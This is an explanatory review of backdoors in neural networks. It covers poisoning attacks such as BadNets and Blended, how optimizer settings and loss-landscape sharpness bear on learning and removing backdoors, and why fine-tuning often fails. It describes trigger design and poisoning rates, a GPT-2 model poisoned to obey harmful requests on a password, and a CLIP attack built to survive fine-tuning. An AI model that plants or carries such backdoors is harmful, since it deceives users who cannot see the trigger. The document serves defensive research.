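# Loss-landscape sharpness, learning rate and optimizer choice in learning and removing neural-network backdoors

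## Backdoors, fine-tuning and the terms of optimization

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen output when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. People take this risk when they train on data they have not checked, download a trained model, or pay an outside company to train one. Most experiments on backdoors use small image classifiers, which need so little compute that researchers can train them hundreds of times.

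The attacker supplies the data, but the training procedure turns it into weights, and ordinary settings such as the size of each training step can determine how well the network learns the backdoor. The same settings matter when someone tries to remove the backdoor by training further on clean images. We therefore need to know both what makes a network learn a trigger and what makes later training erase it.

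### Planting a backdoor through the data

The simplest case uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker paints a 3 by 3 white square into the bottom right corner of 5,000 training images and changes their labels to class 0, airplane. A network trained normally on the whole training set still classifies an ordinary frog image correctly, but classifies a frog image with the white square as an airplane.

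This attack, BadNets, was the first in the field. The version above is the default in a widely used benchmark, *BackdoorBench*. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested 8 attacks against 9 defences on 4 datasets and 5 network designs. An enlarged version (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 20 attacks and 32 defences. The public code (SCLBD, *BackdoorBench*) includes downloadable backdoored models, so different groups can test their defences on the same weights.

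Three numbers describe a backdoored model. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, here 10%. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. Inputs from the target class are excluded because, if that class is "airplane", a network that labels an airplane with a white square as an airplane gives no evidence of a backdoor. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) drops these images before calculating ASR, which leaves 9,000 test images on CIFAR-10.

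The *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives results for BadNets at five poisoning rates. The network is PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional design used in most experiments in this field.

| Poisoning rate | Images with the square | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.23% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.06% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.73% |
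| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.74% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.03% |

With fifty marked training images, the attack had essentially no effect beyond the network's ordinary errors, which would label about 1% of images from the other classes as "airplane". With five hundred, it redirected three in four images. Clean accuracy hardly reveals the attack, since the same network reaches 93.90% when trained on unpoisoned data. Small differences between papers mean little here. For example, Zhu and colleagues follow the benchmark's configuration at a 10% poisoning rate, and their BadNets model has a clean accuracy of 91.82% and an ASR of 93.79%.

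Five other attacks turn up again and again in work on removal:

- Blended mixes a whole picture, usually of Hello Kitty, faintly into each poisoned image. The benchmark's supplement gives the picture a weight of 0.2; Zhu and colleagues use 0.1, a fainter trigger under the same name.
- SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack, hides a short string in the image with an auto-encoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images), so the changed pixels differ from one image to the next.
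- The low-frequency attack (LF) adds a smooth pattern without fine grain, because fine-grained artefacts make many other triggers easy to detect.
- WaNet bends the image slightly with a fixed warp.
- The label-consistent attack (LC) makes images that look like ordinary members of the target class and carry its label, but whose features inside a pretrained network resemble those of other images with the trigger on.

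Two of these attacks differ from simple data poisoning. In WaNet the attacker controls the training process as well as the data, so Wu and colleagues class it separately. The label-consistent attack can mark only images of the target class, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 of those. A poisoning rate of 10% therefore marks every airplane image in the training set, which probably explains why the label-consistent model in Zhu and colleagues' experiments has a clean accuracy of only 84.55%.

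### What the defender has, and what counts as success

Purification means changing a trained model's weights to remove a backdoor. The defender usually has the weights and a small set of clean images, commonly 5% of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), but does not have the poisoned data or know the trigger.

A good result combines a low ASR with a high clean accuracy, and either one alone is easy to get. Neural Cleanse is a method that reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the network to ignore it. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to their BadNets model, the ASR fell to 0.90%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 57.22%, which makes the classifier close to useless. To put both changes into one figure they define a defence effectiveness rating:

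DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that reduces the ASR from 100% to zero without reducing accuracy scores 1. The benchmark also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Robust accuracy can stay low after the ASR has dropped, because the model may stop classifying a triggered image of a frog as an airplane but still misclassify it as a cat.

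The simplest purification method is vanilla fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights on clean images with the ordinary loss. Zhu and colleagues did this for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images. It worked well on the BadNets model, reducing the ASR from 93.79% to 1.70% while lowering clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. On the Blended model, it reduced the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Both runs used the same network design, amount of clean data and training settings.

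### Gradient descent and its settings

Training adjusts the weights w, some eleven million numbers in PreAct-ResNet18, so as to lower a loss L(w). The loss measures how badly the network's predictions fit the labels, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The factor η is the learning rate. It sets how far the weights move for a given gradient.

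Computing the gradient over the full dataset at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it on a small random sample, called a minibatch. One pass through all the data is an epoch. Each minibatch gives a slightly different gradient, and this minibatch noise perturbs the weights more when the learning rate is high or the batch is small.

Fine-tuning also takes far fewer steps than the original training. BackdoorBench trains on 50,000 images in batches of 128 for 100 epochs, or about 39,000 updates. Fine-tuning on 2,500 images in batches of 256 for 100 epochs takes about 1,000. Even at the same learning rate, the defender has only about one fortieth as many steps to undo the effect of the attacker's data.

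Practitioners rarely use SGD in its bare form. The version in the benchmark has momentum, which keeps a running sum v of past gradients and moves along that:

v ← μv + ∇L(w), then w ← w − ηv

With the usual momentum coefficient of μ = 0.9, gradients that keep pointing the same way accumulate to as much as ten times the size of a single gradient, while gradients that keep reversing largely cancel. The benchmark also applies weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

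A schedule lowers the learning rate during training. On CIFAR-10, BackdoorBench uses a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate from its initial value along half a cosine wave. The attacks in *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2023), a study of how to train clean models on poisoned data, use a step schedule, with a rate of 0.1 for the first 50 epochs, then 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 for 50 epochs each.

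The general settings in the benchmark's supplement include the optimizer, momentum, weight decay, batch size and schedule, but not the initial learning rate. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the benchmark, lists 0.01 for CIFAR-10 with the same batch size and number of epochs. Two papers can therefore both report on "a BadNets model trained with SGD" even if one model's initial learning rate was ten times the other's.

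Adam, the other common optimizer, gives each weight its own step size. For every weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

w ← w − η m/√s

Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about the learning rate, η, at each step. Comparing the two optimizers at the same learning rate, such as 0.01, therefore doesn't equalize how far they move the weights. This could matter for backdoors if clean images produce only small gradients for the weights that respond to the trigger.

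### The loss landscape

In a loss landscape, the weights are a position and the loss is the height at that position. Training moves downhill until it reaches a low point, or minimum. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Researchers measure sharpness in several ways.

The learning rate affects how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. For a single weight w with loss λw²/2, the curvature is λ, and a larger λ means a narrower valley. The gradient is λw, so one step with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηλ). The weight converges to the minimum if ηλ is below 2 and diverges if it is above 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, descent can settle in any valley whose curvature is below 200; with 0.1, the limit drops to 20. Real loss landscapes are not parabolas, and momentum shifts the threshold, but large steps still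 make it hard to stay in narrow valleys.

A backdoored network has two losses worth watching. The clean loss L_c is the loss on untriggered examples with correct labels, and the poisoned loss L_p is the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label. If p is the poisoning rate, training on the attacker's dataset minimizes

L(w) = (1 − p)L_c(w) + pL_p(w)

so it pushes both down. The defender has only clean images and can compute only L_c. Nothing in that objective directly calls for L_p to rise. The network also fits clean images well before fine-tuning begins, which leaves ∇L_c small and the weights with little reason to move. Zhu and colleagues offer this as their hypothesis for why fine-tuning fails against the harder attacks. On this picture, removal has to come as a side effect of movement in the clean landscape, and the learning rate, the noise and the optimizer all affect how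 much movement there is and in which directions.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

One optimizer looks for flat ground on purpose. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted networks that do better on new data, and they built on earlier evidence that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. Their method, SAM, replaces the loss at w with the worst loss within a distance ρ of w:

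minimize over w: max L(w + ε), taken over all shifts ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

An exact search for the worst shift would cost too much. SAM instead treats the loss near w as a straight slope, in which case the worst shift of length ρ points directly along the gradient. Each update then has two steps:

1. Climb: ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖
2. Descend: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε)

The second step takes its gradient at the higher point but applies it to the original weights. Each update computes two gradients, so it needs about twice as much compute as a step of SGD. The exact derivative of the objective also has a term with second derivatives. Foret and colleagues leave it out to save time, and in a first experiment, including it unexpectedly made results worse. They recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default. SAM supplies only the gradient, so the descent step can use SGD with momentum or another standard optimizer.

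The one-weight parabola shows why this favours flat regions. At a positive w, the ordinary gradient is λw, while the SAM gradient is λ(w + ρ). The extra term, λρ, grows with the curvature, so it has little effect in a wide valley but keeps moving the weight around in a narrow one, even when the weight is almost at the bottom.

On CIFAR-10, SAM cut the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6%. Foret and colleagues also found that it made training more robust to wrong labels. This may be relevant to backdoors, since a BadNets dataset contains many wrong labels, but the finding does not necessarily carry over. Random label errors contradict one another, whereas the attacker's wrong labels all agree and come with a visible cue. Zhu and colleagues use SAM for purification, after the backdoor has been learned, in an adaptive form called FT-SAM that lets large weights shift further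 in the climbing step.

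## Are backdoored models in sharper minima?

Using SAM to remove a backdoor makes most sense if backdoored networks sit in sharper minima than benign networks, which are trained only on clean data. The main evidence that they do is in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024), which measured much higher curvature in backdoored image classifiers than in a benign one. However, Wu and colleagues studied the same network design on the same dataset and found that the loss of most backdoored models was relatively flat on clean images. The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of images and labels, because a network's loss landscape depends on both.

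### Measures of sharpness

When the weights w shift by a small amount ε, the loss changes as follows:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·ε + ½εᵀHε

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the last term accounts for the whole change in loss.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Papers on backdoors usually report the largest eigenvalue, λmax, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. Many also report the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. SAM minimizes the highest loss within a radius ρ of the current weights. At a minimum of the loss, the largest rise within that radius is about ½λmaxρ².

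In a two-weight example, the loss L = ½(50w₁² + 5w₂²) has a Hessian with largest eigenvalue 50 and trace 55. A shift of length 0.1 from the minimum along w₁ raises the loss by 0.25, while the same shift along w₂ raises it by 0.025. A shift of that length in a random direction raises it by about 0.14 on average. This average depends on the trace divided by the number of weights. With millions of weights, the curvature in the worst direction can be thousands of times the average.

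The full Hessian of PreAct-ResNet18 would have more than a hundred trillion entries, which is too many to write out. Researchers instead multiply the Hessian by a vector, which takes about as much computation as a couple of gradients, and repeat the multiplication until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. Karim et al. and Wu et al. both used PyHessian, a software package for such estimates.

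### The learning rate and the sharpest stable minimum

On the one-weight parabola λw²/2, where each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, descent is stable only while η is below 2/λ. Suppose η = 0.1 and the weight starts at 1:

- With λ = 5 the factor is 0.5, and the weight moves to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125.
- With λ = 50 the factor is −4, and the weight moves to −4, then 16, then −64. Each step overshoots the minimum and lands four times as far away on the other side.

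In a network, the same condition applies along every eigenvector, so the largest eigenvalue, λmax, must stay below the limit. Momentum raises this limit to 2(1 + μ)/η, which is 380 for η = 0.01 and μ = 0.9.

A network's λmax depends partly on its training settings, so we can attribute a difference in λmax between a benign and a backdoored network to the backdoor only if both followed the same learning-rate schedule.

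### Karim and colleagues' measurements

Karim and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs, using SGD with momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell tenfold every 100 epochs. They then computed the Hessian on a single batch of 200 images. The benign value in the table comes from the same group's earlier paper, *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023).

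| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Multiple of benign value |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 20.1 | 1 |
| SIG | 514.1 | 26 |
| LIRA | 562.8 | 28 |
| Dynamic | 564.2 | 28 |
| BadNets | 573.8 | 29 |
| Trojan | 616.3 | 31 |
| SSBA | 684.4 | 34 |
| Blended | 715.5 | 36 |
| Label-consistent | 717.6 | 36 |

Four of these attacks have not appeared earlier in this report. SIG overlays faint sinusoidal stripes on images of the target class without changing their labels. LIRA learns a nearly invisible trigger, Dynamic generates a different trigger for each image, and Trojan uses a pattern designed to strongly activate chosen neurons.

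The gap is large and appears for every attack. The traces are also high, from 6,625.8 for BadNets to 8,046.4 for Trojan. Averaged over about eleven million weights, the BadNets trace gives a curvature of about 0.0006, compared with 573.8 in the steepest direction. The sharpness is therefore concentrated in a small number of directions, and a random change to the weights would hardly reveal it.

Karim and colleagues also tracked λmax during training for four attacks. The backdoored and benign networks differed little early on, but after about 100 epochs, when clean accuracy and ASR had nearly levelled off, the backdoored networks were much sharper. Karim and colleagues take this as a sign that learning both the clean and backdoor tasks creates the sharpness.

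The learning rate also fell from 0.01 to 0.001 at epoch 100, which raised the stability limit on sharpness from about 380 to about 3,800. All eight sharpness values for backdoored networks are above 380. If these values describe the loss that SGD was minimizing, the networks could hardly have settled at such sharp points before the drop. The timing is therefore consistent with either the backdoor or the smaller steps causing the increase in sharpness. If the benign network followed the same schedule, however, smaller steps alone would not explain why its sharpness stayed at 20.1.

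The 2024 paper extends the analysis to five other convolutional architectures attacked with BadNets on CIFAR-10, and to a ResNet34 attacked in five ways on 12 classes of ImageNet, which has larger photographs. These plots mainly compare backdoored networks before and after purification, so they add less to the comparison with benign networks.

### Which images and labels went into the Hessian

Karim and colleagues reported the same λmax and trace in both papers for the attacks that both tables cover, but they described the data differently. In 2023, they wrote that they computed the loss on the clean training set. In 2024, they wrote that they used training samples with their true labels, which the appendix defines as clean images together with triggered images. Both descriptions can be accurate only if adding the triggered images did not change the values.

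If the high sharpness values come from triggered images, the defender cannot measure or reduce this sharpness directly, because the defender does not have those images.

Giving triggered images their true labels also creates a mathematical problem. A backdoored network is almost certain of the attacker's label, so its loss against the true label is very high. For one image, the Hessian of the usual classification loss is

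H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ(pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ

Here zₖ is the network's score for class k, J holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, pₖ is the predicted probability, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. When the network is nearly certain, the middle factor of the first term, diag(p) − ppᵀ, is close to zero. If the label is the attacker's, p and y also agree, so the second term is small and the landscape tends to be flat. If we replace the attacker's label with the true one, pₖ − yₖ becomes about 1 for the attacker's class and about −1 for the true class, so the second term can be large even though the weights haven't changed.

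The network is also far from a minimum of this relabelled loss. The gradient is no longer zero, so λmax alone does not describe how the loss responds to a small change in the weights. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that once a defence has worked, the weights are no longer at a minimum for poisoned data, so a Hessian computed on those data is not a meaningful measure of sharpness.

At a 10% poisoning rate, a batch of 200 training images would contain about 20 triggered images, enough to raise the average curvature considerably. But relabelling cannot explain every row of the table. The label-consistent attack and SIG mark only images of the target class, so their poisoned training images already have the correct labels, yet both models still have λmax above 500. Those two rows are better evidence for real sharpness than the BadNets row, because the ambiguity about labels doesn't affect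 them.

### Separate measurements on clean and triggered images

Wu and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by computing the loss landscapes for clean and poisoned samples separately. They drew 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images and estimated the Hessian of PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poisoning rate, once with each type of sample.

On clean samples, most of the backdoored models were relatively flat. The exception was WaNet, the warping attack, with a λmax of 176.2. Wu and colleagues call this very sharp, but it is only about a third of the smallest backdoored value in Karim and colleagues' table. If Karim and colleagues did use only clean images, the two groups' measurements of curvature conflict. Differences in training may contribute, since the benchmark uses 100 epochs and a cosine schedule.

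On poisoned samples, sharpness depended on the attack. For the low-frequency attack, SIG and Trojan, which all use one trigger for every image, the poisoned landscape was even flatter than the clean one. For Dynamic, SSBA and WaNet, whose pixel changes depend on the image, it could be very sharp. It was also sharp for BadNets, although BadNets uses the same white square for every image. Wu and colleagues suggest that a path of strongly activated neurons in the BadNets model might be responsible.

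These results are evidence against a general rule that a backdoor sits in a sharp minimum of its own loss. They are weaker evidence about the clean loss, because Wu and colleagues compared the backdoored models with one another, and a "relatively flat" backdoored model could still be sharper than a benign one.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) inserted backdoors into trained networks by changing selected weights, so the networks never had to fit poisoned data. This allows an indirect comparison with networks that learned their backdoors from poisoned data. If fitting both clean and poisoned data sharpens the clean loss, the networks trained on poisoned data should be sharper on clean images than the hand-edited ones.

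The table gives their mean λmax on clean images for small fully connected networks, with the standard deviation over 100 random batches of 128 images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Dataset and trigger | Trained on poisoned data | Hand-edited |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, square | 30.86 ± 4.84 | 33.87 ± 8.45 |
| SVHN, checkerboard | 32.80 ± 4.43 | 34.06 ± 8.36 |
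| SVHN, random pattern | 35.70 ± 5.80 | 33.81 ± 8.28 |
| MNIST, square | 2.42 ± 0.85 | 2.60 ± 0.73 |
| MNIST, checkerboard | 2.81 ± 1.34 | 1.27 ± 1.64 |

The two columns are nearly equal except for the MNIST checkerboard, where the spread is wide. Training on poisoned data did not noticeably sharpen the clean loss of these networks. The test is indirect because the edits themselves might increase curvature, and the table has no untouched network for comparison. The networks are also far smaller than PreAct-ResNet18.

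The standard deviations also help us judge how reliable Karim and colleagues' single-batch estimate is. On clean SVHN images, they are roughly 15 to 25% of the mean, so an unlucky batch would not produce a 26-fold gap. The spread is much larger on triggered images (17.91 ± 49.57 for one hand-edited network), so a single batch containing a few of them could give a very unreliable estimate.

### Curvature after a backdoor is gone

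A second line of evidence is how λmax changes when the backdoor is removed. In the 2023 paper, Karim and colleagues fine-tuned their BadNets model on about 500 clean images. When they trained all the layers, λmax fell from 573.8 to 4.42 and the ASR fell from 100% to 4.87%. When they trained only the last layer with SGD, both stayed high, at 556.1 and 98.27%.

Sharpness and attack success moved together here, but the final sharpness is less than a quarter of the benign network's 20.1. Fine-tuning on a small dataset evidently lowers the measured sharpness by more than the backdoor raised it, perhaps because the network becomes very confident on those few images. Fine-tuning a benign network in the same way would show how much of the drop is related to the backdoor.

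Karim and colleagues report in 2024 that adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that are especially sensitive to changes in their weights, reduced λmax in the BadNets model to 8.42. But Wu and colleagues found that defended models were generally sharper than undefended ones on both clean and poisoned samples, and they name this pruning method as one of the clearest cases.

The after-purification figures also need independent replication. For BadNets, Blended, Trojan and Dynamic, the 2024 paper reports the same λmax, trace and ASR for its new method, to the last printed digit, as the 2023 paper reports for a different method. The two tables should therefore not count as separate confirmations.

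### The theoretical argument

Karim and colleagues support their measurements with a theorem about Lipschitz constants. The gradient of a loss is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of weight settings w₁ and w₂,

‖∇L(w₁) − ∇L(w₂)‖ ≤ K‖w₁ − w₂‖

The smallest such K is a ceiling on curvature: λmax cannot exceed it anywhere. Theorem 1 states that the constant for poisoned samples, K_b, is larger than the constant for clean samples, K_c, and that K_b governs the overall loss of a backdoored model when all samples have their true labels. The argument that backdoored minima are sharper then runs as follows:

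1. A backdoored network has to fit two kinds of data, clean images with true labels and triggered images with the attacker's label.
2. A few weights are highly sensitive to the trigger, and a small change to them makes the network ignore it. Small changes to the remaining weights hardly affect the recognition of ordinary images.
3. After such a change, the gradient on triggered images with true labels drops sharply, while the gradient on clean images hardly moves. Therefore K_b is larger than K_c.
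4. A larger Lipschitz constant means a sharper minimum. Therefore the backdoored network is in a sharper minimum than the benign one.

The first premise holds by construction for attacks that change labels. The second is an empirical assumption, which Karim and colleagues base on earlier work on pruning. It may be true of some attacks, but a backdoor can survive weight changes large enough to damage the network's ordinary performance. When Hong, Carlini and Kurakin added random noise to the weights of their hand-edited networks until clean accuracy dropped by 5%, the ASR stayed at 98% or above. This does not refute the premise, because random noise might miss a few critical weights.

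The step to the third premise has a gap. The proof argues that the poisoned gradient changes more than the clean gradient under one kind of weight change, but this does not establish which gradient has the larger Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of gradient change to weight change over all pairs of weight settings, and some other pair, far from the trained network, might give a larger ratio for the clean gradient.

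Even if K_b is larger than K_c, the fourth premise fails. A Lipschitz constant bounds curvature from above everywhere, but it does not determine the curvature at the minimum that training reaches. For example, a loss of a single weight with a curvature of 5 everywhere has K = 5. Another single-weight loss, with a curvature of 1 within a distance of 1 from its minimum and 100 farther out, has K = 100 but a flatter minimum.

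The theorem therefore shows at most that backdoored networks could be sharper. The case that they are sharper rests on the measurements.

### Sharpness in the input and in the weights

Karim and colleagues give a more intuitive reason in their 2023 paper. A trigger changes an image slightly but the prediction completely, so they infer that the loss must be uneven as a function of the weights. But this only shows that the model is sensitive to changes in its input, and the loss can still change gently as the weights change.

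*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) separates these two kinds of curvature. In linear regression, the Hessian with respect to the weights is XᵀX, where X is the matrix of inputs, so changing the labels does not affect weight curvature. The largest eigenvalues come from cluster averages, and adding a small trigger to a small share α of the inputs shifts those averages by at most about α times the size of the trigger.

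Granziol and Flynn also trained logistic regression on MNIST with and without poisoning. This model has a single minimum, so differences between training runs cannot distort the comparison. Poisoning raised the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian only marginally for the weights but much more for the input pixels. They conclude that weight curvature cannot measure data poisoning. They acknowledge that their derivation, which covers only simple linear models, does not extend to deep networks. Still, their results show that a model can learn a trigger without moving to a noticeably sharper minimum.

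### The rescaling objection

Sharpness also depends on how a network's weights represent its function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that one can change the weights of common networks to make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose its output is abx and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 is then a minimum, where λmax equals a² + b². With a = b = 1, λmax is 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, λmax is 100.01, although the network computes the same function. Any deep network with ReLU activations, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero, can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the outputs unchanged.

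Batch normalization, which PreAct-ResNet18 uses, makes λmax depend on scale in another way, because it rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. Where it directly follows a convolution, multiplying that convolution's weights by ten barely changes the function but divides the curvature along those weights by a hundred. A difference in weight norms between a benign and a backdoored network could therefore produce a difference in λmax by itself.

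This objection is weaker in practice, because nobody deliberately rescaled the networks in these experiments and gradient descent is more stable at some versions of a function than at others. In the two-weight example, it is stable at a = b = 1 for learning rates up to 1, but at a = 10 and b = 0.1 only up to about 0.02. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) reports an experiment in which measured sharpness jumped after rescaling, then quickly fell with further training. Two networks trained in the same way are therefore unlikely to differ by an arbitrary rescaling.

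Karim and colleagues report only λmax and the trace, both of which change under rescaling. A fairer comparison would use a measure that rescaling cannot change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes multiplying each layer's curvature by the squared norm of its weights. For the weight a in the example, the curvature is b², so the product is a²b², which equals 1 at both minima.

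### Whether any second task would do the same

Even if backdoored networks are in sharper minima, the backdoor itself might not be the cause. Karim and colleagues attribute the sharpness to the network having to learn two data distributions, but many harmless datasets also require this. Wrong labels might also sharpen a minimum, since the network has to memorize exceptions to what it has learned about ordinary images.

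To separate these causes, one could train several networks on the same schedule and change only the poisoned 10% of the data. That 10% could be triggered images with the attacker's label, the same images with their true labels, untriggered images with random labels, or examples of a harmless second task with its own visual cue. If all the networks reached equally sharp minima, high curvature would indicate a more complicated dataset, not specifically a backdoor.

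Karim and colleagues did not run this control in either paper. They predict that training on triggered images with true labels would produce a robust clean model, because the network would treat the trigger as ordinary variation in the images, but they report no curvature for such a model. Wu and colleagues and Hong, Carlini and Kurakin also left the control out of their curvature measurements. SIG and the label-consistent attack have high curvature values even though they add no wrong labels, which suggests that wrong labels are not necessary for sharpness. These values do not show whether a harmless second task would have the same effect.

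### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional or fully connected image classifiers. In 2023, Karim and colleagues expected their finding to hold for vision transformers but wrote that this needed further study. The 2024 paper tests purification on a vision transformer, but the additional architectures in its curvature analysis are all convolutional.

Among transformer language models, *CLIBE* (2024) found the opposite pattern. Its method detects backdoors whose triggers vary from text to text by perturbing a model's weights and examining how well the altered model assigns texts to the target label. After this perturbation, ten backdoored models had much smaller Hessian eigenvalues than ten benign ones. The Hessian covered about 1.8 million weights, equivalent to three square matrices and their biases. A flatter landscape makes sense because the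 backdoored models had already learned a general way to produce the target label. The result concerns the target-label loss of altered models, so it does not directly contradict a claim about the clean loss of the original models.

Granziol and Flynn trained GPT-2, a small language model, to comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a password. When they ranked all tokens along the steepest direction of the loss with respect to the input, the pieces of the password placed between 57th and 97th in the poisoned model and beyond 30,000th in the clean one. The backdoor was clearly visible in input curvature, but the experiment did not measure the sharpness of the minimum in the weights.

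*Assimilation Matters* (2025) also found smoother landscapes around backdoors, in models that link images with text. Its method searches for an internal feature that produces backdoor-like behaviour, and such a feature can be found even in benign models. Around that feature, backdoored models had smooth, symmetrical basins, while benign models had irregular surfaces. Again, the axes are not weights but directions in the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent its inputs.

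*BadCLIP++* (2026) measures weight curvature in three backdoored models trained to match images with captions. The largest Hessian eigenvalue (λmax) of the backdoor loss was 160,000 for the paper's own attack, 327,000 for an earlier attack called BadCLIP, and 423,000 for a variant of BadCLIP with an added trigger-injection step. These figures are not directly comparable with the 573.8 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because the loss and model design differ. Among the three models, λmax varied by a factor of more than 2.5 depending on the attack. An attacker can therefore aim for a flatter backdoor, and the flattest of these three came from BadCLIP++, which was designed to survive fine-tuning.

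## Trigger neurons and why ordinary fine-tuning leaves them in place

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian describes the loss as a whole, so it does not identify which weights carry a backdoor. Many removal methods assume that a fairly small group of neurons, the trigger neurons, carries most of the backdoor. If so, fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor when it leaves these neurons almost unchanged.

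### Measuring a neuron's response to the trigger

In work on convolutional networks, a "neuron" usually means one filter, a block of weights that slides over its input and produces a grid of activations called a channel. The last convolutional layer of PreAct-ResNet18 has 512 filters with 4,608 weights each.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced the trigger-activated change (TAC) to measure how strongly a channel responds to a trigger. For channel k of a given layer,

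TAC_k = average over test images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x′)‖

where F_k is the channel's grid of activations and x′ is the same image with the trigger added. Suppose that adding the white square to a frog image changes two cells of the grid, by 0.3 and 0.4, and leaves the others alone. The change then has length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The average of these lengths over the test images is the channel's TAC, and sorting a layer's channels by TAC puts the most responsive ones first. In a BadNets model, Zheng and colleagues found a few channels in some layers with values far above the rest.

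Computing TAC requires the trigger, so it can be used to study a known backdoor but not to find an unknown one. It also measures only how much a channel responds to the trigger, and a channel that responds strongly can still have little effect on the output if later layers give it little weight. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measure the effect directly by setting one filter to zero and recording how much the clean and poisoned losses rise. For some filters both losses rose, so one filter can serve both ordinary classification and the backdoor.

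### A Blended backdoor before and after fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues used TAC to examine why vanilla fine-tuning had reduced the ASR of their Blended model, which had a 10% poisoning rate, only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 93.44% to 92.48%. After fine-tuning, the features of triggered images just before the final layer still formed a separate cluster.

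Zhu and colleagues then compared the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning. Most norms barely changed. They also computed the gradient of the clean loss for each filter, using one minibatch of 256 images from the first epoch. All the gradients were very small, and those for trigger neurons were no larger than the others. Fine-tuning therefore had only a weak effect on every filter in the layer, including the ones that responded to the trigger.

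A stable norm is weak evidence that the weights didn't change, because a norm measures only length. If a filter's weights go from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the norm is 5 both times, although the weights have moved by about 1.4. The small gradients are better evidence, but they come from a single minibatch.

Small changes in weight norms cannot by themselves explain why fine-tuning fails, because they also occur when it succeeds. In models with a 5% poisoning rate, Zhu and colleagues saw only minor changes in weight norms after fine-tuning for all ten attacks they plotted. Yet at that poisoning rate, fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets from 89.52% to 2.50%, while the ASR of Trojan stayed above 99%. Perhaps the BadNets backdoor depends on a more precise arrangement of weights, which a small change can disrupt.

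### Why clean images supply so little gradient

The usual classification loss has a gradient that shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the right answer. For one image,

∇L = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇zₖ

where zₖ, pₖ and yₖ are again the score, the predicted probability and the label for class k. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, none of the factors pₖ − yₖ is larger than 0.001. At a probability of 0.6, the factor for the correct class has a size of 0.4, or 400 times as much. A triggered image with its true label would give factors close to 1, but the defender has no such images.

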